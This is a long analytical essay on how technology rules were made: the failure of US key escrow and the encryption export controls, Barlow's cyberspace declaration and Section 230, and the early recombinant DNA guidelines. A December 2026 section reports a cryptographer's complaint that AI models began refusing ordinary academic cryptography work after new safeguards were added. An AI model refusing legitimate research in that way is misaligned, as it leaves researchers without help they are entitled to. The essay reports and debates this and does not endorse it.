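In the summer of 1996, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, also published a report on cryptography policy that Congress had requested. Thirteen of the sixteen panel members had security clearances and many were former officials, so critics of the administration expected the panel to defend its policy. Instead, the panel recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that export controls should gradually loosen. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy. Clinton's transfer of the export rules to the Commerce Department also changed little at first, because State Department staff moved with them.

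The plan also needed foreign governments to cooperate, since a message from Boston to Berlin could be reliably read only if both countries had a working arrangement. France was in favour, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), then a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in its policy on cryptography, and the European Commission rejected the idea outright in October. The Clinton administration stopped pursuing it over roughly the same period.

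### What the participants remember

Jarvis and Martin tried to find out which of these pressures defeated the plan. They took four possible reasons from earlier writing: the spread of cryptographic knowledge, the constitutional cases, conflict with Congress, and the industry's fear that nobody abroad would buy products to which the US government had a key. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they asked 55 people for interviews. About 30% replied and 11 agreed. Five of the 11 had worked for or advised the government, two came from the software industry and four from civil-liberties groups. The interviewers asked everyone the same questions, and asked an open question about the deciding reason before naming any of the four.

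Participants in the debate gave PGP little credit for defeating the plan. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had advised the FBI and supported Clipper, thought it had "no impact at all" because ordinary people found it too hard to use. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, remembered it as background noise. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. Technical criticism got more credit. In 1997 leading cryptographers published a report on the risks of key escrow, and Jim Dempsey, a civil-liberties lawyer, recalled that officials could no longer answer critics by saying "trust us".

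McConnell also said that the court cases never came up in the policy papers his committee sent to the president. Jarvis and Martin suggest two reasons. The Justice Department reviewed those papers and may have preferred not to mention legal trouble, since it oversees the FBI, which wanted key escrow. Or its lawyers may have thought they would win. Few of the 11 gave much weight to Congress, where bills for and against encryption kept appearing but none passed.

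Most credited industry with defeating the plan. McConnell called it "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said everybody understood that the plan would fail without companies' support. Microsoft paid for much of the lobbying, mostly through trade associations. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, once spent a whole day with Bill Gates planning how to overturn the rules. Bidzos also recalled Clinton telling him at a fundraiser in late 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the industry's concern for foreign sales was most likely the decisive reason, and that the other three mattered much less.

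Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed that industry had been a big influence. He thought the court rulings had brought the policy "to its knees", and that behind the rulings was a public so angry about privacy that the administration could not go on. Jarvis and Martin doubt that he could see the industry's lobbying from his part of the agency. Their doubt is reasonable, but other witnesses also had a limited view. McConnell saw the committee's papers but not the Justice Department's private advice, and Baker had left the NSA three years before the policy ended.

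Baker thought industry and the privacy groups defeated key escrow together. He wasn't sure that privacy groups and academics could have beaten it alone, but he said they usually won with Silicon Valley on their side. He also thought the industry's main argument was weaker than it looked, because companies could perhaps have escrowed the keys for Turkish products in Turkey, under Turkish courts. Nobody examined this idea because nobody looked to the NSA for market research.

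There are good reasons to treat these accounts with caution, partly because the interviewees were remembering events about 24 years old. Jarvis and Martin warn that some may still be bound by secrecy and others may be protecting their reputations, and Bidzos had an obvious interest in saying that industry won. The 11 interviewees did not include Gilmore, Hughes or anyone from the Justice Department. Still, Denning, who had wanted Clipper to succeed, and McConnell, who had helped run the policy, both blamed industry for its failure. Their accounts count for something because neither had a reason to flatter the software companies.

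### The case for the cypherpunks

Jarvis has elsewhere given the cypherpunks much more credit, saying they led the successful battle against the Clinton plan. The two judgments are compatible if leading a fight means starting early and being the most vocal. The cypherpunks' mailing list carried over 98,000 posts between 1992 and 1998, and many of its most active members were professional cryptographers. Timothy May, their main theorist, rejected a proposal to adopt a more respectable name. He argued that other groups already had lawyers to talk to the press, and that the cypherpunks were useful as "the outrageous side".

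May's argument is plausible, since a radical group can make moderate critics look reasonable. But if he were right, officials should have noticed the radicals, and those whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed mostly remembered Microsoft. The industry was also probably organising against the export rules before the cypherpunks existed, since Bidzos and Gates held their planning day shortly after their companies became partners in 1991. Companies could see the threat from foreign competitors without a manifesto. In June 1993, two months after the Clipper announcement, a trade association with more than a thousand members published a survey that found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones.

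The industry was a less steady opponent than this suggests. Many companies had joined the key-recovery alliance when the government offered them export relief in return. Bidzos told Jarvis and Martin that he had always thought the government should have some capability for access, and Denning said the companies wanted export relief. Some of them might have settled for a better offer. Privacy campaigners could not have been won over that way. They also helped to make the industry's fear realistic, because a company's foreign sales were at risk only if foreigners objected to American access. Some governments opposed the plan in the OECD on civil-liberties grounds, so ideology may have had more influence through foreign governments than through anyone in Washington.

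### Why the export limits fell two years later

The government kept most of its export controls after it abandoned key escrow. In September 1998 it allowed freer export of 56-bit products and dropped the demand for key recovery, but by then customers wanted 128 bits. Later that year American diplomats persuaded 32 other countries to exempt only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits from export controls. Then news spread of Echelon, an American and British system for intercepting commercial communications, and European governments lost interest in helping. A bill to remove most controls, known as SAFE, passed all five House committees that had to consider it. On 16 September 1999 Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would relax the controls itself.

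The order of events rules out some explanations for one retreat but not for the other.

| Event | Before key escrow ended (late 1997)? | Before the export announcement (September 1999)? |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann releases PGP, 1991 | Yes | Yes |
| Blaze finds the flaw in Clipper, 1994 | Yes, by three years | Yes |
| Patel rules for Bernstein, 1996–97 | Yes, but the government appealed | Yes |
| OECD declines to endorse key escrow, 1997 | Yes, by months | Yes |
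| Appeals court rules for Bernstein, May 1999 | No | Yes, by four months |
| SAFE bill clears five committees, 1999 | No | Yes |
| Appeals court rules for Junger, April 2000 | No | No |

The appeals ruling for Bernstein cannot have helped to end key escrow, but it may well have influenced the change in export rules. When Gore spoke, no higher court had ruled on whether the controls were constitutional. The court withdrew its opinion about two weeks later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The panel never did, because the government issued its new rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the government saw a danger of losing in the Supreme Court and was delighted to avoid it.

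The terms of the January 2000 rules are better evidence of who defeated the plan than the dates are. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, which the software industry had been asking for. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, which suited the NSA because such networks were its main targets. People who published source code on the internet only had to notify the government. Bernstein's lawyers had fought for something close to this, but it was of little use to companies that sold finished software.

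The appeals court had ruled on source code, not on the finished programs that companies sell, so its ruling probably explains only one clause, the less commercially valuable one. Even that clause has another possible explanation. Diffie and Landau argue that open-source software had made the old controls unworkable, because if an operating system left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could read its source code and add encryption themselves. This is the builders' view, and it fits open-source software in general better than it fits PGP.

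The new rules lasted even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

### Hidden access and new demands

The NSA kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, Bullrun, to defeat widely used encryption by secret means, including influence over technical standards. According to a British intelligence document from 2010, the effort had been under way for a decade, so it began around the time the public controls ended. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have turned to secret methods because it had lost the public argument.

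The best-known example is a standard for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Researchers found a serious weakness in the standard in 2007, and *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered it. RSA, the company that Bidzos had led against Clipper, had made this generator the default in one of its products. Key escrow, by contrast, was proposed publicly, so Blaze could test it and the industry could refuse it.

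Other governments have kept asking for access. British officials have suggested that messaging companies could silently add an investigator to an encrypted conversation. Others have proposed that phones should compare users' pictures with a library of known child-abuse images before encrypting them. Jarvis and Martin report that civil-rights groups and companies together defeated these ideas. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child abuse would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for such material. In February 2025, after press reports of a secret British order to open encrypted cloud backups, Apple stopped offering that form of encryption to new customers in Britain. It is hard to say who won, because Apple refused to build the access but British customers lost the protection anyway. Most ordinary software now uses encryption, so any such demand is more disruptive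 than it would have been in 1993.

### The dispute of December 2026

The argument over cryptography research has now returned. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and on 2 December the NSA had called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Nobody has said publicly which standards are weak. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models have broken something or only weakened the mathematical assumptions behind it, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research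 presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

Accounts of what the NSA asked for conflict. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that the agency wanted the companies to pause this research and leave further work to small teams cooperating with it. The Yeshiva World's *Code-Breaking Fears* relays a Reuters story that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already frozen sensitive work at the agency's request, and that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the options also included limits on what commercial AI users could do to find weaknesses. By 8 December, the agency was disputing that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their statement, the companies did not announce a pause,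 but said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The coalition that Baker described has partly re-formed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts both say research controls would harm national security. Castro (2026), writing for a Washington think tank in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, also argues that everyone is more exposed to flaws when researchers cannot look for them. The AI companies argue against slowing legitimate research, but their own new safeguards slow some of it.

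In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) considers the safeguards on AI models the real danger. Colleagues have told him that the models now refuse ordinary academic work that they would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the NSA could gain the control over independent research that it failed to gain in the 1970s, without any new law.

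The comparison with the voluntary system of 1980–81 supports him on one point. Cryptographers who ignored that system could carry on with pencil and paper, but those who need a powerful AI model depend on the few companies that run one. An informal understanding between these companies and the NSA could therefore bind people who never agreed to it. Users can't copy the model, as they copied PGP, when it stays on a company's servers. The companies also have less reason to resist than Microsoft had, because they would probably lose few customers by refusing cryptography questions. The counterargument is that a working attack on the encryption behind banking could do immediate harm, which an academic paper on ciphers in 1978 could not.

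### Which explanation fits

The interests view fits the end of key escrow best, though the industry's case became convincing only when the OECD and the European Commission refused to go along with the plan. In June 2000 the European Union ended export controls on encryption within its borders and to close trading partners, without a court ruling like Bernstein to force it. The United States matched the change within weeks so that its companies could compete. Courts were evidently not necessary for a government to give up such controls, although the American rules on source code might well have been stricter without Bernstein.

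The cypherpunks contributed most clearly to the lawsuits, through Karn, Junger and Gilmore's foundation, even though Hughes had told them to write code and not to worry about the law. Their part in the lawsuits gave them influence on the second retreat but very little on the first, which is roughly the opposite of the usual story that they beat Clipper.

Three sets of papers could show that this judgment is wrong: the files of McConnell's committee for 1997, the Justice Department's advice on Bernstein from the summer of 1999, and the drafts of the January 2000 rules. If government lawyers warned the White House that they expected to lose in the Supreme Court, George was closer to the truth about the courts than the other interviewees, at least for the export rules. If the source-code clause was already in a draft before May 1999, the Bernstein ruling was not the reason for it.

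## The early internet: whether a declaration of independence shaped the law

On 8 February 1996, President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, the first overhaul of American communications law in more than sixty years. One part of it, the Communications Decency Act, made it a crime to show "indecent" material to minors online. The same day, John Perry Barlow, a former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, responded from the World Economic Forum in Davos with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), in which he told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online and should leave cyberspace alone.

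American internet law turned out to be unusually permissive, and both admirers and critics of Barlow have connected this to his declaration. The dispute is over whether libertarians like him wrote that law or only put into grand words what others were doing for other reasons.

### No consent, no location, no force

Barlow later admitted that he wrote the declaration during a party, going off to dance between passages, according to Techdirt's *25 Years Later* (2021). It still contains an argument, which rests on three premises:

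1. Governments draw their just powers from the consent of the governed, and internet users had never given theirs.
2. Cyberspace lies inside no country's borders. Legal ideas such as property, identity and movement depend on matter, and there is no matter there.
3. People online have no bodies, so nobody can keep order among them by physical force.

He concluded that order would have to grow out of ethics, enlightened self-interest and concern for the common good.

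Barlow's premise about consent is weak, because Americans who went online in 1996 could still vote for the Congress that regulated them. Barlow himself acknowledged that he had no mandate from internet users. He also largely undercut his premise about force when he wrote that users would go on consenting to governments' rule over their bodies, because a government that can arrest people for what they type has plenty of influence over what they type.

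The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu disputed the premise about location in their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* Their main example is a 2000 case in which a Paris court ordered Yahoo, a Californian company, to stop French users from seeing Nazi memorabilia on its auction pages. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its users were. Experts told the court that the company could identify about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked people to state their nationality. The court could reach the assets of Yahoo's French subsidiary, and in January 2001 Yahoo took the items down. Goldsmith and Wu argued that governments seldom need to chase individual users, because they can put pressure on the companies that carry, host and find material for them. Jovan Kurbalija, who trains diplomats in internet policy, writes in CircleID's *Thirty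 Years of Original Sin of Digital and AI Governance* that every email is a set of pulses in cables and servers, each located in one of 193 countries.

A government that controls its own cables still cannot easily remove a page from a server abroad, as Barlow's defenders can point out. This explains why France could punish Yahoo more easily than an American hobbyist with no property in France, but it is a much smaller claim than independence. The Internet Hall of Fame's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (2015) records that Barlow, looking back in 2004 on his earlier optimism, said "we all get older and smarter".

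### Section 230 and the Prodigy ruling

The declaration cannot have caused Section 230, the most important American internet law, because Clinton signed it on the day Barlow published. Barlow was attacking the Telecommunications Act, which already contained Section 230 in the same part as the indecency rules. The House had approved Section 230 by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, and House and Senate negotiators had settled the final wording by the end of January 1996. According to Techdirt, most internet activists were not thinking about Section 230 that day.

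Section 230 grew out of a libel case. Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of the law, described its origins to a Senate committee in *The PACT Act and Section 230* (2020). Under American law, a newspaper is as responsible for a libel as the person who wrote it, but a newsstand is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know about it. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe, an early online service, as a newsstand. Its competitor Prodigy wanted to attract families, so it published rules of conduct and hired moderators. After an anonymous user accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud, a New York judge ruled in May 1995 that Prodigy's control over its users' posts had made it a publisher. Other judges did not have to follow the ruling, but it made moderating nothing the safest policy for an online service.

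Chris Cox, a Republican congressman from California, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a bill to reverse the ruling five weeks later. In its final form it works as follows:

1. If a user posts something unlawful, the user is responsible, and courts may not treat the service as the publisher or speaker.
2. If a service removes material in good faith because it finds it objectionable, nobody can hold it liable for doing so, even if the Constitution protects the material.
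3. Nobody may sue under a state law that conflicts with these rules.
4. The protection does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property or material that the service itself helped to create.

The first rule could have meant only that every service should be treated like a newsstand. But in November 1997, a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that a service keeps its protection even when it knows about the post. Kosseff's testimony describes a later case in which a man's former boyfriend impersonated him on a dating app and invited strangers to act out rape fantasies. About 1,100 men responded, and many came to his home or workplace. He complained to the company about 100 times and received only an automated reply, but the courts dismissed his suit.

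Kurbalija argues that the declaration and Section 230 "fed each other", since the fantasy of a separate cyberspace helped justify exceptional treatment in law. That idea could have influenced the judges in *Zeran*, who ruled after Barlow published, but their ruling can be explained without it. They wrote that Congress wanted to keep government interference to a minimum, and the statute says so in almost the same words, which Cox and Wyden drafted in the summer of 1995, before the declaration.

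The drafting history also counts against the idea that libertarians wrote the law. As introduced, the bill stated that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, had no authority over the economics or content of the internet. Cox told the House that he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. The negotiators deleted the FCC clause, which was the closest to Barlow's demand, and added the bar on conflicting state lawsuits instead. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (Kosseff, 2023) found no record of why they made either change.

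### Who wanted Section 230

Cox (2020) describes Section 230 as an idea that he and Wyden, his fellow legislator, came up with themselves. The two had agreed over lunch to look for issues so new that neither party had a fixed position. Cox, who built his own computers and subscribed to both CompuServe and Prodigy, read about the Prodigy ruling and thought it perverse. He writes that no company or lobbyist contacted him, that he and Wyden never heard from the leading internet services, and that it is a myth that they meant to protect an infant industry.

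Other evidence makes parts of this hard to accept. Kosseff (2019), in *The Law That Keeps Twitter Free From Lawsuits Was Forged Over Ice Cream*, describes Cox and Wyden as working with technology companies and civil-liberties groups. Wyden, whose state was losing timber jobs and gaining technology ones, asked why anybody would invest in a technology company if they might be personally liable. In July 1995, Prodigy quoted a joint statement by Cox and Wyden in a press release about its libel case. The company could have copied a public statement without speaking to either of them, but it was clearly following the bill. Cox was also writing while Congress was considering several bills to change the law, when it helped his case to say that industry had no part in it.

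The online services had been asking the Senate for something similar. The chapter *truth, justice, and a little bit of sex chat*, from Kara Swisher's 1998 book about America Online (AOL) and reposted in 2025, describes their campaign against the indecency bill sponsored by Senator Jim Exon of Nebraska. Exon later compared the internet to an adult bookshop that let children browse freely. Lawyers for AOL, Prodigy, CompuServe and Microsoft met in late 1994, months before the Prodigy ruling. AOL's lobbyist, Bill Burrington, had worked for the telephone-services industry and had seen sex lines ruin the reputation of every 900 number. He proposed parental controls as the alternative to a ban.

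The services and the civil-liberties groups did not always work together. Some campaigners at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a newer group in Washington, preferred to let Congress pass a plainly unconstitutional bill and have the courts overturn it. Burrington thought AOL could not take that risk. When the Center's director, Jerry Berman, brought Exon's aide a letter of opposition from dozens of organisations and companies, the aide pointed out that every signatory except the civil-liberties groups had already come to negotiate. In March 1995 Exon accepted a draft that would have freed companies from responsibility for content they did not produce, though anti-pornography campaigners soon won back much of what they had lost.

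Telephone and cable companies had far more lobbyists, but those lobbyists were working on other issues. Kosseff told ProPublica that press coverage of the Act was mostly about matters such as long-distance competition, because that was where the lobbyists were. The companies probably helped Section 230 mainly by pushing for the Act that contained it. The Cox-Wyden bill never left a subcommittee, according to EFF, so Cox and Wyden attached it to a bill that the telephone industry needed Congress to pass.

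The House voted 420 to 4 for the bill that became Section 230, which suggests that its supporters did not have to fight very hard. Conservatives could support it as a limit on bureaucracy, liberals as a protection against censorship, and both as a help to parents. People who would later be libeled had no organized group to represent them, and Kosseff found little sign that any interest group opposed the bill.

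### From an FBI visit to the Supreme Court

The movement had a clearer influence through the courts, and that work began well before the declaration. Barlow (1990) traced the EFF to a visit in Pinedale, Wyoming, from an FBI agent who normally investigated livestock theft and had brought a stack of documents about computer crime that he did not understand. Barlow discussed the problem on the WELL, the online service that Stewart Brand had helped to start, and set up the EFF with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and John Gilmore. The EFF lists Brand on its first board. When it announced its founding in July 1990, it promised to support litigation over free speech on computers, and on the same day it took on a suit against the Secret Service on behalf of Steve Jackson Games, a games publisher. Kapor and Barlow (1990) had already described cyberspace as a "standing wave"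 in the web of communications, an image Barlow reused in Davos.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the EFF and other plaintiffs challenged the indecency rules on the day Clinton signed them. Libraries, publishers and companies including AOL brought a second suit, which the courts combined with the first. The challengers deliberately left Section 230 out of their case. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in *Reno v. ACLU*. Seven justices joined the main opinion, and the other two would have kept a narrower part of the law.

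Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, gave several reasons. Congress had not defined "indecent", so speakers could not know what speech could send them to prison. Senders had no practical way to check their readers' ages, so a rule meant to protect children would silence adults. Parents could use filtering software instead. Courts had allowed stricter rules for broadcasting partly because radio frequencies are scarce and programmes can reach listeners without warning, but neither was true of the internet.

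Most of this reasoning came from older free-speech cases, and the facts came from a lower court's hearings on how the internet worked. Yet Stevens described cyberspace as a medium "located in no particular geographical location", which is close to Barlow's second premise. The movement's vocabulary had reached the Court, but Stevens did not draw Barlow's conclusion. He assumed that the government could regulate the internet within constitutional limits.

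The EFF probably made little difference to this ruling. The ACLU had fought censorship since 1920 and did not need a theory of cyberspace to do so. Companies had their own reasons to sue. Senators had also expected a challenge, and some told Patrick Leahy, the bill's main opponent, to leave the matter to the courts. The EFF's earlier work may have helped to explain the technology, but the case would almost certainly have gone ahead without it.

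### Advice to leave the market alone

The libertarian text with the best claim to influence in Washington was *Cyberspace and the American Dream* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994), published in August 1994. It argued that the powers of mind were overtaking the "brute force of things" and called for a new "Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age". Its sponsor, the Progress & Freedom Foundation, was close to Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in January 1995. That June Gingrich said that Exon's bill violated free speech, and the House leadership then supported Cox and Wyden. The timing and Gingrich's ties to the foundation make the text's influence plausible. But Gingrich had long been interested in computers, and Cox had his own reasons, so the text may have given Republican leaders better language for a position they already held.

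The manifesto's practical advice on telecommunications had less influence. In a passage reproduced by Elon University, it warned Washington against forcing telephone and cable companies to build duplicate networks. It argued that contrived competition between them would not deliver the interactive, more civilised society that Kapor and Berman had sketched. Moore (1995), in *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age*, thought that the manifesto's promoters, "both alleged and concealed", revealed its purpose. Congress let telephone companies sell television but generally stopped them from buying the cable company in their own area. On this point, Congress therefore neither followed the manifesto's advice nor gave any hidden promoters what they wanted.

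On 1 July 1997, five days after *Reno*, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and it advised governments to avoid undue restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple. These principles resembled those of the manifestos, but the framework also asked governments to enforce contracts, protect copyright and support encryption products with key recovery. Barlow, by contrast, had denied that property applied online at all. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who wrote the framework, wanted the state to help a new market grow.

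Copyright offers the most useful comparison, because the same movement faced the same Congress with a strong industry on the other side. Barlow had mocked laws that treated ideas as a product like pig iron. But Section 230 excluded intellectual property from the start, and in 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which banned tools for breaking copy protection and required services to remove infringing material on notice to avoid liability. An American website may therefore ignore a complaint about a libel but takes a serious risk if it ignores one about a song. The theory of cyberspace applies equally to both, but record companies and film studios had lobbyists, unlike people defamed by their neighbours.

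### How long the rules lasted

The copyright industry's next large demand, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), failed. It would have let courts order American companies to cut off foreign sites accused of piracy. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for a day, Google covered its logo, and millions of people signed petitions or contacted Congress. Within two days, congressional leaders shelved the bill and its Senate counterpart, which Senator Wyden had already blocked for months. Campaigners had warned about the bills before most of the public noticed them, but they also had the support of Google and other large platforms, so it is hard to tell how they would have done alone.

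In 2018 Congress removed some of Section 230's protection from sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. The EFF opposed the change, but the large platforms' trade association had endorsed a revised version. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 2, with Wyden voting against it.

*Reno*'s protection of online speech has also weakened. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Texas to require pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages, applying a more lenient test than Stevens had used.

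Europe had neither the First Amendment nor Section 230, but it also protected hosts. A European Union directive of 2000 shielded them from liability until they knew about unlawful material, and required them to act quickly after that. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept that rule and added duties for large platforms to assess and reduce risks, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the act. Some protection for hosts was therefore likely even where Barlow's ideas had little political support. The American system went further by protecting hosts that knew about unlawful material.

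In August 2026 a federal appeals court in California limited the effect of that addition, holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a series of posts on Techdirt, report that more than 3,000 suits against Meta, TikTok and other companies can go forward as a result, and that the companies must wait until a case ends before they can appeal on this ground. Masnick thinks the law's main value was that it ended weak cases early, before legal costs forced sites to delete lawful posts. The judges relied partly on the negotiators' report of January 1996, which described the changes to the House text as "minor modifications" and is reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230's Legislative History*. Kosseff replies that the added ban on lawsuits, which nobody explained, changed what the law was for.

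Congress has been slower. In 2024 the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee responsible for the law proposed ending it after 2025. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to repeal it two years after the bill's enactment. Neither proposal had become law by the August ruling. Cox has argued that repeal would kill the internet, according to FIRE, a free-speech group. Legislators have made more progress on children's safety. The House passed a bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), and a Senate committee has advanced four competing proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

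### Interests, courts and a useful vocabulary

The interests view explains the pattern best, provided that it covers weak opponents as well as rich allies. Campaigners for an open internet won in 1996 when hardly anyone organised against them, won in 2012 with Google, and lost on copyright in 1998 and on trafficking in 2018. The institutions view explains *Reno*, since the First Amendment would probably have defeated Exon's bill with or without Barlow's declaration. Persuasion mattered mostly before 1996, because by then Gingrich, Cox and many other legislators already thought government could easily spoil the internet. Barlow expressed that belief most famously, which is probably why people remember him as its source.

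Cox's and Wyden's office files from June and July 1995 would show whether Prodigy or any other company helped with the bill. The negotiators' drafts from the following winter might show who removed the ban on FCC regulation and who proposed the ban on lawsuits. If an online service proposed the ban on lawsuits, Cox's account would need serious revision. If the Center for Democracy and Technology or the EFF proposed it, the movement had a larger part in Section 230 than the surviving record suggests.

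## Recombinant DNA and stem cells: rules made through research funding

From 1976 the main American rules on genetic engineering were conditions attached to research grants, and Congress never voted on them. In 2001 President George W. Bush used the same method to limit research on embryonic stem cells, and in 2009 President Barack Obama lifted the limit by executive order. The dispute is over whether people with strong convictions can set the rules for a technology without legislation, by controlling who gets research money and on what terms. This method is quicker than passing a statute, but a government can attach terms only to its own money, and the next administration can change them.

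### Joining genes from different species

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has assembled from more than one source, often from different species. By 1973 an ordinary laboratory could make it:

1. An enzyme cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs, leaving ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme.
2. The scientist mixes the fragments with plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA that the enzyme has cut open, and some fragments join the rings.
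3. Bacteria take up the rings and copy them each time they divide, so that one foreign gene soon becomes billions.

The usual host was *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a toxin gene might spread from a laboratory to people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm to an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning with SV40. This monkey virus causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan through Berg's graduate student, telephoned Berg to object to putting the virus's genes into "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

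### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists worldwide to join its eleven signatories in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories conceded that they were judging a potential risk with little evidence. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines.

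The scientists who called for a pause on recombinant DNA research were giving up work they could have done themselves, unlike most people who signed the AI pause letter of 2023. Some had helped invent the technique. This probably made it easier to persuade competitors. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on nuclear fission, those who wanted credit for their discoveries refused.

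About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Reporters could attend if they published nothing until it was over. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, won support for using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend on physical barriers alone. On the last evening a law professor described the damages that scientists might owe if someone fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might write their rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks". The organisers spent that night drafting a statement, and only four or five people voted against it the next day. They included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, who feared that the recommendations would become law.

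The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was based on the principle that precautions should match the estimated risk. It set four levels of precaution, each adding to the one before.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard and expect it to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
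| Low | The new combination should not make the host more harmful or an infection harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
| Moderate | There is a real chance of creating something that could cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened host bacteria |
| High | An escape could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste |

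Berg and colleagues advised against some experiments at any containment level, including those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

### How the guidelines bound researchers

Donald Fredrickson, who later wrote the history of Asilomar, issued the full guidelines as NIH director in June 1976. They ranked laboratory containment from P1, the least strict, to P4. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, explains that they bound only NIH-supported research. A committee of federal agencies then agreed to impose them on everyone who received federal money for such work. Universities depended so heavily on that money that few academic biologists could ignore the rules. NIH could also punish violations.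 It withdrew some of Martin Cline's funding after the Californian blood specialist gave recombinant genes to two patients abroad in 1980 without approval.

Private companies could ignore the guidelines, though most complied. In less than two years, the letter's demand had gone from a voluntary pause to an enforced condition of research funding.

### The Cambridge moratorium

On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, held a hearing on a P3 laboratory the university wanted to build. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the antiwar protests, had been warning residents about the laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the group and the mayor turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health, which a city already had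 legal power to regulate.

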